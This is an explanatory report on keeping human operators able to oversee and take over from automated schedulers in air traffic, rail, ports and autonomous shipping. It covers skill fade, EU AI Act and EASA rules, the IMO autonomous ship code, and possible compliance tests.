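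Controllers can hide a systemic fault by reliably correcting its effects. If they make the same correction 20 times a shift, three shifts a day, they make 21,900 corrections a year. At eight seconds each, these take only about 49 hours, so a manager who counts working time will see little reason to pay for new software. But if controllers miss 1 per cent of the corrections, the fault goes uncorrected 219 times a year. A rule that any frequently repeated override must be reported to the engineers would expose such faults.

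In the air traffic example, engineers turn controllers' complaints into technical specifications, and developers analyse which recommendations controllers accepted or rejected. Changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before anyone uses them, so controllers need a safe way to work around a fault in the meantime. Compliance staff, who are separate from operations, can demand evidence, order corrections and suspend a system.

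### Keeping the skill to take over

People with the authority to intervene must still be able to do the work themselves. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study covered 1,443 patients but was observational, so changes in workload or in the patients could explain part of the drop.

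Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports on tests of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This is worrying for scheduling, where the manual skill is almost entirely mental. A dispatcher has to remember which trains conflict and work out how a delay will affect each of them.

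Real failures are too rare to provide enough practice. If a scheduler fails completely once every two years and five teams share the shifts, each team will face a failure about once in ten years. If each team ran one simulated failure every three months, it would practise 40 times in those ten years.

Regular manual running reduces performance comparatively little. In the simulator study of London signallers, they scored an average of ten percentage points lower with manual route setting than with ARS. If a signaller worked manually for half an hour of a 36-hour week and lost the same ten points then, the weekly average would fall by only about 0.14 points. Manual running is safest in quiet periods, but these don't prepare signallers for a closed platform and a queue of late trains, so simulator practice is still necessary. No study appears to have measured how much of either kind of practice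 a person supervising a scheduler needs.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand each system's capacities and limits, watch for faults, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how many staff a control room must have.

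Few schedulers are likely to fall directly under these requirements. Software that only carries out rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act. A system that does count is high-risk only if it meets further conditions, many of which depend on whether it is a "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed that term. A system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems meant solely for optimisation or efficiency.

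The new definition also includes components whose failure endangers health and safety, whatever their purpose. A port scheduler would probably fall outside this part of the definition if a separate system reliably prevented collisions, but a scheduler that could send a vehicle into an area where people were working might be covered.

Most of the Act does not apply directly to a list of products that includes aviation, rail and marine equipment, and the 2026 regulation moved machinery to that list. For automated cranes and similar machines, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

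The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic management. It also includes software that allocates work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. A scheduler that gave urgent jobs to the fastest crane drivers could therefore be high-risk because of its effect on the drivers, even if it posed no danger to anyone.

The requirements for these listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Models on the market before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as their design does not change significantly. Until the requirements apply, the main duty affecting control-room staff is a general duty to support their AI literacy. Under the 2026 regulation, employers need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

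### Aviation guidance

The Act applies to aviation indirectly. *Article 108* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing the details and sorts AI into three levels. Level 1 assists a person. At Level 2, people and AI work together, and AIN (2024) reported that such systems can make decisions automatically under human oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent, according to EASA (2026).

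By this description, a tool such as SMART, whose recommendations need a manager's approval, would be at Level 1. A scheduler that acts unless a controller vetoes its decision would be at Level 2. At Level 3, a rule that relied on the user's awareness would make little sense if no user were present, so safety would have to depend more on design and on monitoring by other people.

EASA published its first proposed guidance on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025, as the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records. The guidance covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes human factors, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the framework to each branch of aviation. Consultation on EASA's Level 3 paper closed on 12 August 2026. These documents guide the design and approval of AI, but ordinary air traffic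 rules still govern how many controllers are on duty.

EASA also treats the loss of skill as an ethical risk to assess, according to slides published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Aviation professionals share that concern. In an EASA survey, they rated their acceptance of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and about two-thirds rejected at least one of eight proposed uses.

### The code for autonomous ships

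The International Maritime Organization (IMO) covers operators in more detail in its code for autonomous cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

The code's text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), gives every ship one responsible master at any time. The master may work from a remote operation centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness and take control. They should also be able to override the software quickly enough to minimise risk and disruption.

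The code goes further, stating that operators should always be prepared to take over autonomous functions without risk to the task. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence on people who have fallen out of the loop, especially if one operator is watching six ships. The code partly addresses this problem by requiring fallback states, predefined conditions that a ship enters when it can no longer operate within its limits.

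Each ship needs its own minimum manning document, and a centre that runs several ships also needs an approved plan for sharing watches and other tasks. The manning chapter sets no maximum number of ships per operator, but if the authorities approved a centre's operators for one ship, adding a second may require a review of that approval. The code also classes an abnormal situation that affects several ships as an alarm, which suits failures with a common cause, such as a lost communications link.

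Remote operators need qualifications that at least meet the international standards for seafarers, plus training in remote work. However, national authorities may accept remote experience in place of time at sea when they renew certificates. An operator could then stay qualified while losing their feel for a ship, a loss that worries Porathe.

The code requires operators to keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. That may be long enough to investigate an accident, but it is short for finding patterns. The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. A fault that recurs every two weeks would appear about 13 times in six months of records, but only about twice in 30 days.

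### Testing compliance

An inspector can easily check whether a log or a manning document exists, but will find it much harder to check whether a person has "ample time" or is sufficiently aware of their own tendency to trust the software. Gaube and colleagues note that such criteria are difficult to measure and that standard evaluation methods may not be enough. The tests below are possibilities, and none of the three sets of rules gives a pass mark for them.

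| Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Freeze a simulation and compare the operator's answers with its true state |
| Resistance to over-reliance | Insert faulty plans among good ones and count how many the operator accepts |
| Timely override | Time the whole intervention, including the machine's response |
| Adequate staffing | Simulate a failure that affects many machines at once and record the longest wait |

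An inspector needs many trials to show that an operator succeeds reliably. After seeing 59 successes and no failures, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident only that the operator's true success rate was above 95 per cent. Showing a rate above 99 per cent with the same confidence would take 299 trials without a failure, or about 50 hours at ten minutes each. The same limit applies to judging a scheduler by its run of good decisions.

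Even then, the operators would know they were being tested and would probably be more alert than in the sixth hour of a quiet night shift. Unannounced trials during normal work would be more realistic, provided the faulty plan existed only on the screen and could never reach a real vehicle.
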